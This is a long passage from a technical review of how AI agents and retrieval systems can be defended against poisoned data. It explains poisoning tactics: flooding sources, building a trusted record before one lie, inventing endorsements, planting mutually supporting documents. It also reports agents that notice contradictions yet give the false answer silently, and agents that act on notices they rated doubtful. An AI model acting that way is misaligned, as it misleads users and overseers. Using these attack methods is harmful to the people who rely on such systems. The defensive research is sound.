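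The method cannot use this test directly, because the false values are not known at first. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate copying and truth together, in a loop like the one above. In the first round, sources 1 and 2 also look like copies, with a probability of 0.87. That falls to 0.18 as the estimates of the true values settle, while sources 3, 4 and 5 remain strongly suspected of copying. Their three votes for BEA count as only about 1.25, but that still beats UCI. Once the method also estimates each source's accuracy, source 1 gains weight, and by the fourth round all five answers are correct.

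The check for copying must start in the first round. Otherwise the copied values win the vote, the method treats them as true, and sharing them no longer looks suspicious. Copy detection is also difficult at scale. In 2015 the Knowledge-Based Trust team still considered it an unsolved problem for billions of web sources.

### Flooding and building a good record

The Obama example shows that flooding can work with only a few pages. If an attacker adds three pages that give Kenya as the answer and the system still assigns every page an accuracy of 60%, Kenya leads five to four, and the probability of this false answer rises from 0.4% to 94%.

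Copy detection makes this harder, but an attacker can design the pages to avoid it. If two planted pages share one false value and differ on three unimportant facts, the odds of copying change by a factor of 40.2 × 0.2³, or about 0.3, so the pages look more independent than they did before the comparison. If the false value wins the vote, their agreement on it no longer looks like evidence of copying.

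An attacker can also publish true facts for months and then add one lie. Suppose a site has 999 correct facts and one false one, so its estimated accuracy is 99.9%. By the formula above, with ten possible false answers, the site multiplies the odds of the false value by 9,990. Two honest sources with 80% accuracy multiply the odds of the true value by only 40 × 40, or 1,600. The lie gets a probability of about 86%, and a third honest source would be needed to outweigh it.

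A site can earn a high score with true facts that are easy to find. Knowledge-Based Trust reports that 12 of the 100 high-scoring sites checked had too few non-trivial facts. A trivial fact was, for example, that a film on a Hindi film site was in Hindi. The system can score a site separately for each type of fact, so a good record on film languages need not carry over to dates of birth. But when a page has fewer than five extracted facts, one version of the system combines it with others from the same site. This improves the estimates for honest pages, though it would also let a planted page on a reputable site benefit from that site's record.

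Truth discovery is therefore better suited to accidental errors than to a deliberate lie about one fact. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, who presented the truth-discovery system VERA, also conclude that no single method suits every case. For an important fact, it would be safer to limit how much any one source can contribute, however good its record.

### Answering from each passage separately

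RobustRAG, a defence for systems that retrieve text passages, limits each passage's influence without estimating how reliable its source is (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*). The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage, and the software then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer based on it, but it cannot make the model dismiss the other passages.

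For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and one is planted. If the other nine produce six votes for "no sanitiser", two for "sanitiser" and one abstention, the planted passage can raise "sanitiser" only to three. In general, an attacker cannot change the result if the leading answer among the genuine passages is ahead by more votes than there are planted passages. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

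Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from only the frequent keywords. The other version builds the answer one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when reading each passage separately. Each passage can therefore add at most 1 to a token's total.

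On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the keyword version of RobustRAG with Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer no matter what an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. In a test against one specific attack, PoisonedRAG, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG.

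The guarantee requires the useful honest passages to outnumber the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues found that the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted. They consider a small number of planted passages realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. This is less certain for an obscure subject, or for an internal wiki that every employee can edit.

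The method also counts passages rather than sources, so one attacker with four web pages gets four votes. RobustRAG can group passages so that each group produces one answer, but it groups passages that are next to each other in the search results. A defender could instead group passages by the write path they arrived through. The same counting argument would then apply to write paths, although Xiang and colleagues did not test this.

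Knowledge graphs pose a further problem, because an answer may depend on several triples. A model given only the edge from the request handler to the sanitiser can't determine whether the sanitiser leads to the database. Xiang and colleagues leave such multi-step questions to future work and suggest splitting them into single steps.

Later tests found a smaller benefit from RobustRAG. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded an average of 14.3% of the time with RobustRAG and 27.5% without a defence, across five sets of questions. On scientific claims, the attack still succeeded 44% of the time.

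### When whole sources may be malicious

Some systems combine documents from several organisations, any of which might be dishonest. Designers of distributed computer systems call a participant that may behave in any way at all, including lying, "Byzantine". Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, apply this idea to retrieval in a system called SecureCollaRAG:

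1. Each source returns its most relevant documents.
2. Software links documents with similar content, and a neural network uses these links and other features to give each document a credibility score.
3. A language model checks borderline documents against common sense, and the network scores them again.
4. The model that answers the question receives only the documents that score above a threshold.
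5. The system updates each source's reliability, which influences the next round of scoring.

The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3 when fewer than half of the sources were malicious. In these rates, any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. FilterRAG, another defence, removes documents that contain unusually many keywords. "Subtle tampering" is the researchers' own attack, which changes a few details in otherwise normal text.

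| Documents and attack | No defence | RobustRAG | FilterRAG | SecureCollaRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes, PoisonedRAG | 78.8% | 80.1% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Medical notes, subtle tampering | 32.1% | 38.4% | 18.2% | 5.7% |
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | 72.9% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 16.1% |
| Natural Questions, subtle tampering | 65.0% | 51.5% | 42.4% | 27.1% |

SecureCollaRAG did best in all four cases, but not with every model. With Qwen-2.5-14B, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 23.8% of the medical questions against SecureCollaRAG and 14.3% against FilterRAG. The results for subtle tampering may also be inflated, because the researchers used the same method to make the poisoned documents in the training data. RobustRAG's poor results on the medical notes do not contradict its guarantee, which requires genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. Wang and colleagues applied it to each source's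 documents separately, so it may have had few genuine passages when a source was malicious.

SecureCollaRAG also gives a mathematical bound on the risk of accepting a malicious document. The bound assumes that malicious sources are in the minority and act independently, which excludes the case where one person runs several of them. This is a much weaker opponent than "Byzantine" usually implies. The proof also assumes that the neural network can separate malicious documents from honest ones with high probability, which a careful attacker tries to prevent.

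The reliability score reacts slowly by design:

new reliability = β × old reliability + (1 − β) × average credibility of this round's documents

If β is 0.9, a source with a perfect score falls only to 0.9 after a round in which all its documents score zero. If one of its five documents scores zero and the others score 1, it falls to 0.98. This prevents one honest mistake from ruining a source's score, but the small penalty does little to deter an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The system may still reject the false document on its content. None of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues tested begins with a period of honest behaviour.

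Cordon-MAS shows what can happen when planted documents do cooperate. It extracts individual claims from the retrieved documents and gives each one a risk score:

risk = influence on the answer × (1 − support from other documents)

The system rejects any claim with a risk score above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support from other documents has a risk score of 0.9, so it is rejected. If half of the comparable claims in other documents agree with it, its score drops to 0.45 and it passes. But an attacker can plant those other documents too. When Yu and colleagues tried this, planted documents that supported each other passed the check 70.3% of the time.

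### Simple rules against known attacks

Most software settles conflicts with much simpler rules. Dong and Naumann list several, including taking the most recent or the majority value and always using a particular source. An attacker who knows the rule can plant false data that the rule will select.

| Rule | How an attacker gets round it | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Newest wins | Present the lie as an update, as KEPo, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG do | Compare dates only between writers who have the authority to change the fact |
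| Majority wins | Plant several entries or wait for others to copy one | Give each independent source one vote |
| Official source wins | Invent an endorsement, as AuthChain does | Have software identify the source from its login, channel or signature |
| Best record wins | Publish many easy truths first | Score each type of fact separately and limit every source's weight |

"Newest wins" is the worst of these rules for a source that anyone can edit. Xiang and colleagues treat timestamps as unreliable because attackers can manipulate them. But the rule would fail even if every timestamp were accurate, since an attacker usually plants a lie after the truth is already there. Systems still need to accept genuine updates, such as a new company policy that replaces an old one, so the agent should check whether the writer had the right to make the change before it compares dates.

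Accepting the answer most sources give works well against isolated errors and a single planted passage, which is why RobustRAG can offer a guarantee. The method fails when an attacker can add sources more easily than honest writers can.

"Official source wins" is the best of the simple rules when a fact has a clear authority. The package registry determines the latest version of a package, and the source code determines whether a function exists. In the attack on the code graph, checking either one would have exposed the corresponding fake. But the agent has to query the authority directly, because a document can invent an endorsement, as those in AuthChain did. An official source can also be out of date, or an attacker may gain access to it.

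Often no authoritative source is available. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) planted false write-ups among the documents that an AI security agent consulted while solving hacking puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent rejected the false claim after finding code that contradicted it. In another, the agent accepted a false claim about an outside component it could not inspect. Retrieving more documents helped only when some of them contained the correct information. Park and colleagues expect attackers to respond by flooding the sources or slowly building credibility, though they did not test either.

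If the agent can't find an independent source for the sanitiser, no rule for combining sources can raise its confidence above the 87% that the graph alone supports. Another rule on Dong and Naumann's list covers this case by passing the conflicting values to someone who can investigate.

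## Whether models notice and resolve conflicts

A careful analyst who found that the code graph and the source code disagreed would say so before going any further. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, sets the same standard: when two tools contradict each other, the agent should tell the user instead of silently choosing which one to trust. Models often fail to do this, sometimes even after they have noticed the contradiction.

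### When a tool contradicts the model's own knowledge

Older benchmarks such as ClashEval put a wrong passage into the prompt and measured how often it led the model to change a correct answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on agents that call tools themselves. It gave 14 models a web search tool and 418 factual questions, and used another model to rewrite the search results to support a plausible wrong answer. For example, an agent looking up the German chancellor would read that it was Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.

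The agents gave the planted answer in 68.0% of cases, and to 56.4% of the questions that they had answered correctly without searching. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. That fact does not change over time, yet several models switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

The agents adopted implausible wrong answers much less often. They accepted invented names and impossible values in 36.9% of cases, and unrelated answers, such as "11" for the chancellor, in 12.6%. They also trusted a tool that ran arithmetic code less, adopting 35.5% of its plausible wrong results. But GPT-5.4-mini, which could solve 93% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, abandoned about half of its correct answers when the tool returned a wrong number.

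Larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) also found fewer conflicts between memory and tools in larger models. But on a smaller set of questions, the large models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still adopted roughly half of the plausible wrong answers. Even when they had known the right answer, they gave the wrong one 33% to 40% of the time.

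The agents showed signs of noticing conflicts. They often made more tool calls when the results were wrong, and in some reasoning traces a model questioned a result and wrote down the correct answer, but then gave the user the false one. The agents rarely mentioned such conflicts. A defender who reads only final answers will miss these doubts, so it is worth also logging the reasoning and the number of tool calls.

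### When two sources contradict each other

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, made thirteen open-weight models choose between conflicting values in 7,440 pairs of tables. The tables described fictional people, buildings and organisations, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. The two tables in each pair came from different invented sources and differed in one value, such as a person's nationality. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

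Repetition overturned this preference. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting value from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media value appeared | Which value the models favoured | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | Social media | 34 points |
| The same account's table, shown twice | Social media | 30 points |
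| One table that credits two accounts | Government | 6 points |

The models responded more to the number of copies than to the number of sources. Printing one account's table twice had five times the effect of naming a second account in the same table. Search results often contain near-identical passages, so an attacker may benefit from repetition without inventing more sources. Software can remove exact duplicates before the model reads them, but reworded copies are harder to find.

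Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training one small model to answer the same way with and without repetition, and adding a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79%.

When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Newer models that reason first may abstain more often.

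Telling a model what kind of conflict its sources contain can help, but the benefit seems smaller for false information. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) compared a plain prompt with an "oracle" condition that supplied the correct conflict type. The score rose from 36.2 to 87.9 on questions with conflicting opinions, but only from 74.2 to 80.3 on questions where a source was outdated or wrong.

Conflicts in graphs can be harder to see because they may involve several facts at once. *MAGIC* (2025), which introduced a benchmark built from Wikidata-based graphs, found that models still struggle to detect conflicts when they have to combine facts. A planted edge can create this kind of conflict by contradicting a conclusion drawn from several triples without contradicting any one of them.

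A model that flagged every mismatch would raise many false alarms, because honest sources often disagree too. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) compared answers from Wikipedia tables with answers from Wikidata. One question asked who ran fastest in the first 100-metre semi-final at the 2012 Olympics. Wikidata returned Usain Bolt, who won the final, because its records did not distinguish between the semi-finals.

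### Telling the model which sources to trust

Since source names influence models, a defender could also attach a credibility rating to each document. GRAGPoison's developers tested this defense against their own attack. They added a sentence to each passage rating its trustworthiness, with 5 out of 5 for clean passages and 3 for questionable ones. On the MuSiQue questions, the attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

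This was by far the largest reduction among the defences they tested. On the same set of questions, rewording the question or letting the model use its own knowledge lowered the rate by only about two percentage points. Checking several answers for inconsistent reasoning stopped roughly 10% of attacks on two other sets and none on a third.

The test favored the labels, however, because the researchers had planted the false passages themselves and could rate them correctly. A real defender has to rate sources without knowing which are poisoned. Even with this advantage, nearly half of the attacks succeeded. An attacker could also write a high rating into a planted passage, much as AuthChain attacks include invented endorsements, unless software removes such text and adds the real rating itself.

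Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit in web search. Marking a result's reliability as "Low" reduced its adoption in every model they tested, but only partly. More detailed information about the source and its reliability helped slightly less than the label.

### Five defences for the coding agent

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested whether a warning, a second look or more evidence would make models reject false entries in the code graph. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

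| Defence | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | An order to verify tool results or treat outside data as possibly compromised | No measurable effect |
| General request to reconsider | A follow-up message asking whether any of the data could be unreliable | Models flagged 73% to 100% of poisoned cases, and the same share of clean ones |
| Request naming the fake | A follow-up message asking whether an attacker could have inserted the sanitiser | Models caught the fake in 97% to 100% of trials with a real tool |
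| Second tool | A source code search that found no such function | Acceptance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% |
| Edit history | An earlier snapshot of the graph | Models flagged a new node but accepted changed properties in 97% to 100% of trials |

In their reasoning, the models acknowledged the warnings in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but they then accepted the planted data without checking it. If the graph query was their only tool, as in the main tests, they had little to check it against. The paper gives no trial counts for this defence.

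With the general request, each model flagged poisoned and clean cases at the same rate. In 30 trials per model, Claude flagged 100% of each, GPT-5-mini 96.7% and Gemini 73.3%. Such a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of poisoning. The request made the models more suspicious, but they still had the same query result, in which a well-made fake looks like a real function.

The request that named the sanitiser worked much better, but the result is open to doubt because the tool returned the same three functions whatever the model asked. The researchers acknowledge that a model told to look again may have found this odd. When the data arrived as pasted text, GPT-5-mini caught the fake in only 43.3% of trials and Gemini in 26.7%. These lower figures are also hard to interpret, because both models had rarely accepted the claim in that format.

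More seriously, the researchers report no results for the named request on a clean graph. A model asked whether an attacker could have inserted a particular function might well say yes even if the function is genuine. The defender also has to know which node to name, and anyone who already suspects the right node can look it up in the source code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues consider it an open problem to generate such specific suspicions automatically.

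### Why a second source worked

The source code search succeeded because it brought in new evidence. Claude and Gemini each accepted the graph's claim in none of ten trials, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight valid ones. Gemini pointed out the contradiction in nine of its ten trials. The most common response was to report the discrepancy and recommend further investigation, as *AgentAbstain* requires. The samples are small, so zero in ten is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 31%. The search also gave a clear "not found", and a vaguer result might have persuaded fewer models.

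This seems to conflict with the earlier follow-up, in which an agent found no trace of the sanitiser in the company's work records and explained away its absence. The results probably differ because a real function may have no work record, but a function that the application calls should be in its source code. A defender should therefore give the agent a second source that would almost certainly contain the fact if it were true.

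The source code also has its own write path, so an attacker would have to get past code review to fool both tools.

Edit history helped only when it showed something less likely for a genuine entry. An earlier snapshot without the sanitiser showed that it was a recent addition, and the models treated this as suspicious. But when the attack changed the properties of an existing function, the January snapshot showed an unreviewed function and the March one showed a reviewed function with the flaw fixed, as they would after a genuine repair. Even for new nodes, the benefit is uncertain, because every real function is new at some point and the researchers do not report how often the history led models to treat a genuine one as suspicious.

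### Many searches of one poisoned collection

Repeated searches do little to help if the attacker can write to everything the agent searches. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on two fact-checking agents, DEFAME and InFact. Both break a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each, and combine the answers into a verdict.

This approach does help against simpler attacks. One claim was that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A fact-checking agent might ask who first published the letter and find that it came from a satirical website. That search is unlikely to return planted passages that only repeat the story.

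Fact2Fiction predicts the smaller questions and plants false evidence for each of them. It also uses the fact-checker's explanation of its original verdict to find which evidence to contradict and which questions matter most. The table shows how often each attack reversed a correct verdict with about eight planted passages per claim, or 1% of the number of genuine ones.

| System | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction |
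|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG, which searches for the whole claim | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% |

Breaking up the claim lowered PoisonedRAG's success by about 7 to 9 points, but Fact2Fiction removed that protection. The attack reversed nearly half of InFact's verdicts, even though only a quarter of the evidence InFact retrieved was planted. Both agents searched the same poisoned collection for every question, so their extra searches did not add independent sources.

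A filter that removes groups of unusually similar passages cut the attack's success to about 26% on both agents, so He and colleagues are too harsh when they describe existing defences as ineffective. Even with the filter, though, the agents failed to give the correct verdict on 47% of the claims, including those where they judged the evidence insufficient or conflicting. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so current agents may resist the attack better.

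### What a security agent can check

Park and colleagues argue that an agent's response to a false claim depends on what it can use to refute it. In their study of AI security agents, they sort claims into three levels:

1. The files available to the agent, such as source code, can settle the claim. Agents rejected false claims of this kind.
2. The files cannot settle it, but the model may know enough to judge it. The outcome depended on the model.
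3. The claim concerns how outside software behaves when it runs, and neither the files nor the model's knowledge can settle it. Agents consistently accepted these.

In a test on 11 real software vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-documented ones, including Log4Shell. It accepted all seven false claims about the runtime behaviour of software with vulnerabilities disclosed after its training. The remaining false claim concerned the database Redis. An earlier model had accepted it, but Opus 4.6 rejected it by drawing on specific knowledge of Redis. Better models can therefore judge more claims from memory.

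The three levels are more a description of the results than a tested prediction, because the researchers assigned them partly by looking at which claims the agents accepted. Some of the third-level failures may also have been avoidable, since none of the agents tried to check the exact version of the outside software or run it to see what happened.

Unlike the warnings given to the coding agent, a prompt telling the agent to separate claims it could verify using the available files from those it could not worked well here. On five puzzles with third-level claims, the rate at which the agent adopted the false claim fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero. Yang and colleagues also found that prompts asking for verification reduced the adoption of wrong results from all three of their tools, while largely preserving accuracy when the results were correct.

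The likely explanation is that these agents had an alternative to the false information. The security agent could return to a plan based on the source code, and the models in Yang and colleagues' tests could often recall the answer or redo the calculation. The security prompt also included a question that the agent could answer from its files, whereas a general warning is only an instruction to be careful. But a true claim about outside software would get the same "unverified" label as a false one. Park and colleagues report results only for false claims, so they show that an agent can disregard an unsupported claim, but not that it can recognise when a claim is false.

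### Distrusting a claim and acting on it anyway

A model may act on a claim even when it recognises the claim as doubtful. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to use simulated tools to do what the notice required.

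Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out the harmful action for 27% of the false notices it had rated 3 or lower, and Qwen3-14B did so for 99%. The other three models fell in between. Gemini refused every fake request for passwords or payments, but it followed 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, despite giving them an average rating of only 1.7.

Part of the reason is that the user had directly asked for the action. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by nearly half. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models were acting less often overall and were no better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones.

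Asking for the rating was itself a mild defence, since harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points without it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues proposed a related step but did not test it: having the model score its confidence in the origin of each piece of evidence. Such scores might make an agent somewhat more careful, but a low score would not reliably stop it from acting.

Kanaan and colleagues also tested a simple warning about misinformation. The table shows how often each model did what a notice asked.

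| Model | False notices, no warning | False notices, warning | Genuine notices, no warning | Genuine notices, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen. It also helped the models' ratings separate false notices from genuine ones more accurately, so the text of the notices must have contained some clues. A planted node that copies the style of its neighbours may contain no such clues. The warning had a large drawback for Gemini, which followed about three quarters fewer false notices but also nearly half as many genuine ones.

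Training had a stronger effect. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B to refuse 249 false notices and follow 249 genuine ones, then tested it on scam messages and false claims collected from the real world. It carried out the harmful action in 16% of cases, compared with 99% for a version trained only on genuine notices. The share of genuine requests it completed fell from 99% to 84%. When it wasn't asked the rating question first, the trained model carried out 44% of the harmful actions.

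## Deciding whether to act on a retrieved fact

A model that rates a notice as doubtful but follows it anyway lacks a rule for how confident it must be before acting. The required confidence must depend on the stakes, because a level that is high enough for a written answer may be too low for a payment or a software release.

### How sure the agent has to be

Suppose the coding agent can release the web application once it decides that the risk of SQL injection is under control. If the sanitiser exists, the release brings a gain *G*. If it does not, someone breaks into the database and the company suffers a loss *L*. Leaving the application unreleased counts as zero. If the agent believes with probability *p* that the sanitiser exists, the expected value of releasing is

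*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 20, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If the agent allows a 10% chance that someone planted the code graph's "yes", that answer justifies only 87% confidence in the claim. Releasing the application then has an expected value of about −1.8, so the agent should hold back. An agent that mistook a copy of the graph for an independent source would be 98% confident in the claim, expect a gain of about 0.5, and release the application. The copy adds no evidence, so the true expected value would still be about −1.8.

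The exact chance of poisoning barely matters in this case. Even at 1%, the belief is 94%, just under the threshold.

The rule is easier to apply in odds. An agent should act only if the odds in favour of the claim exceed *L*/*G*, the ratio of possible loss to gain. A belief of 87% is odds of about 6.6 to 1, so it justifies any action whose possible loss is less than about 6.6 times its gain. The ratios in this table are invented.

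| Action based on the graph's "yes" | *L*/*G* | Belief needed | Is 87% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a note for an engineer to review | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Lower the priority of the security ticket | 5 | 83% | Yes |
| Release the application | 20 | 95% | No |
| Remove the database's other protections | 100 | 99% | No |

A single confidence threshold for all four actions would be too strict for the first or too lax for the last. Attackers prefer targets where the loss is large, so a company that estimates *L* from its past accidents will probably underestimate it.

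### What one more check is worth

Before giving up on the release, the agent could search the source code. Suppose the search finds the function with probability 0.98 if it exists and 0.05 if it does not. If the search finds nothing, the agent's belief falls to 12% and it holds back, for a value of zero. If the search finds the function, the belief rises to 99% and the agent releases the application. The expected value of this plan is

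0.868 × 0.98 × 1 − 0.132 × 0.05 × 20 ≈ 0.72

where 0.868 is the unrounded belief before the search. Without the search, the best the agent can do is zero, so the search is worth making if it costs less than 0.72.

A check has value only if its result could change the decision. Querying the graph again, or reading a copy of it, is worth nothing here because neither can raise the belief above 95%. A search that covers half the repositories would find a real function only half the time, so it is worth about 0.30. A reviewer who was always right would be worth 0.87, only 0.15 more than the full search, so it makes sense to try the full search before interrupting a reviewer.

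In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same calculation, from 1960s decision theory, to let an agent decide when to ask its user another question. They tested it on a mix of animal-guessing games worth 1 point and medical diagnoses worth 10. With a small penalty for each question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. But nobody in these tests was lying, and the model estimated all the probabilities itself. A model that almost always accepts a well-made fake would estimate them badly, so the defender should supply estimates of how far to trust each source.

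### Five possible responses

Faced with a retrieved fact, the agent can consider these responses in order:

1. **Act**, if the belief exceeds the threshold for this particular action.
2. **Take a reversible step**, which lowers the possible loss. The agent could install the application on a test server that holds no customer data. If that reduces *L* to 2 and *G* to 0.5, the threshold drops to 80%, and a belief of 87% is enough.
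3. **Consult an independent source**, such as the source code.
4. **Ask a person**, and show them where the fact came from and what the agent could not confirm. Someone who sees only the three planted functions may well make the same mistake as the agent.
5. **Decline**, and say what evidence would change the decision.

If an independent check takes only seconds, the agent should make it before taking a reversible step. A step can also be harder to reverse than it looks. In one *AgentAbstain* test, a user asked to cancel and rebook a flight under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which could leave a real traveller without a flight.

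### Why the model should not decide alone

Results from the same benchmark give good reason to enforce these limits outside the model. It contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for 59.5% of pairs.

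Conflicting evidence was the hardest category. In one such task, a file's metadata gave its version as 2024 while the official registry listed 2025. The models averaged 28% on the pairs in this category, where an agent that ignored the details and acted at random could score up to 25%.

The models were not noticeably more careful when the stakes were higher. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. In tasks where the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool result in 74% of the failures, so seeing it was evidently not enough to stop these agents. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only a low balance in the simulated account stopped them. The tasks contained no attacks, each model attempted each task only once, and models released since may do better.

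### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control enforces the limit in ordinary software. It attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along as the data moves, and checks it before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a version built for agents. The simplest scheme for integrity has two labels, trusted and untrusted. Anything a model produces from untrusted data is also untrusted, as in the memory systems that track provenance.

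Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the software checks that the model chose the action without reading untrusted data and that every important input is trusted. A web page falsely claiming that a supplier has changed its bank account then cannot cause a payment, even if the software does not recognise that the claim is false.

The system in *SPA* (2026) also applies the restriction to any action that is conditional on untrusted data. If the agent's plan is "release the application if the graph lists a sanitiser", the release inherits the graph's label.

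An agent that reads one web page could lose permission to take any important action for the rest of the task. FIDES partly avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. A second model, which has no tools, can read a variable and return an answer in a fixed format. CaMeL, a related system, goes further. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks the sources of every value, and allows or denies each tool call.

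Hiding data works when the agent can follow the same steps whatever the data contains, as in forwarding a file. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. Acting on a retrieved fact usually isn't data-independent, because the fact determines what the agent should do. In these cases the software has to decide whether the source is good enough, and that decision depends on accurate labels.

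### Tracing a value through several retrievals

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, take a more flexible approach. Their system learns what an agent's normal work looks like and blocks actions that don't fit. It records where each input to an action came from, then applies up to three checks:

1. A classifier compares the pattern of tool calls and sources with earlier legitimate and malicious runs.
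2. If the result is unclear, software checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, are both familiar and from a trusted source.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

One of the classifier's 17 features is the number of untrusted retrievals in a row behind a value:

- depth = 0 if the value came from the user or a trusted tool
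- depth = 1 + the greatest depth among the retrieval's own inputs, if it came from an untrusted tool

Suppose an agent runs a web search, opens a supplier's page from the results, and uses an account number from that page in a payment. The account number has a depth of 2 because the agent reached it through two retrievals. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an attacker's content has passed through several retrievals to hide its origin. Legitimate research can produce the same pattern, so depth is useful only in combination with other features.

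Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but these figures come from the same runs used to fit its rules. The table compares them with results from stricter tests on the same two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| System | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, fitted and tested on the same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, tested on runs held back from fitting | 93.2% | 87.1% |
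| Agent-Sentry, fitted only on its developers' own benchmark | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| CaMeL, as tested by Sequeira and Iqbal | 99.3% | 31.0% |

These attacks were prompt injections, and a planted fact is harder for Agent-Sentry to catch. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, the judge checks for a command or a claim of authority that seems out of place. A convincing fake invoice contains neither, and the researchers acknowledge that it may get through. Agent-Sentry also ignores attacks that change only the agent's answer, and it relies partly on the model to report where each value came from.

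### Keeping documents away from the final answer

Besides scoring each claim for risk, Cordon-MAS keeps the retrieved documents away from the model that writes the answer. One component reads the documents and reduces them to short claims, such as (Coltsfoot, supports, sleep). After the risk check, another component decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient, and a final one writes the answer from those claims alone.

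In the main tests by Yu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time with their defence, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 27.5% with no defence. Telling a model to look for contradictions was much less effective. On two of the question sets, it lowered attack success from 34% to 24%, and the model still endorsed false claims after its reasoning had identified contradictions.

Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of clean questions. Frequent refusals can make any defence look good, but these mostly replaced wrong answers. The system answered about 49% of all clean questions correctly and about 11% incorrectly, compared with 53% and 47% for the undefended system. When it answered, it was right 78% to 86% of the time. That may be good enough for a reader who can check the answer, but it is well below the 95% needed to release the application.

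The 2.1% figure is also less reliable than it looks. On scientific claims, the attack success rate was 2.0% in one sample and 26.5% in another. When several planted documents supported each other, a false claim passed every stage 63.3% of the time. The first stage, which removes persuasive wording by reducing a document to a bare claim, would also do little against a poisoned knowledge graph, because a planted triple is already a bare claim.

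### When strict rules block useful work

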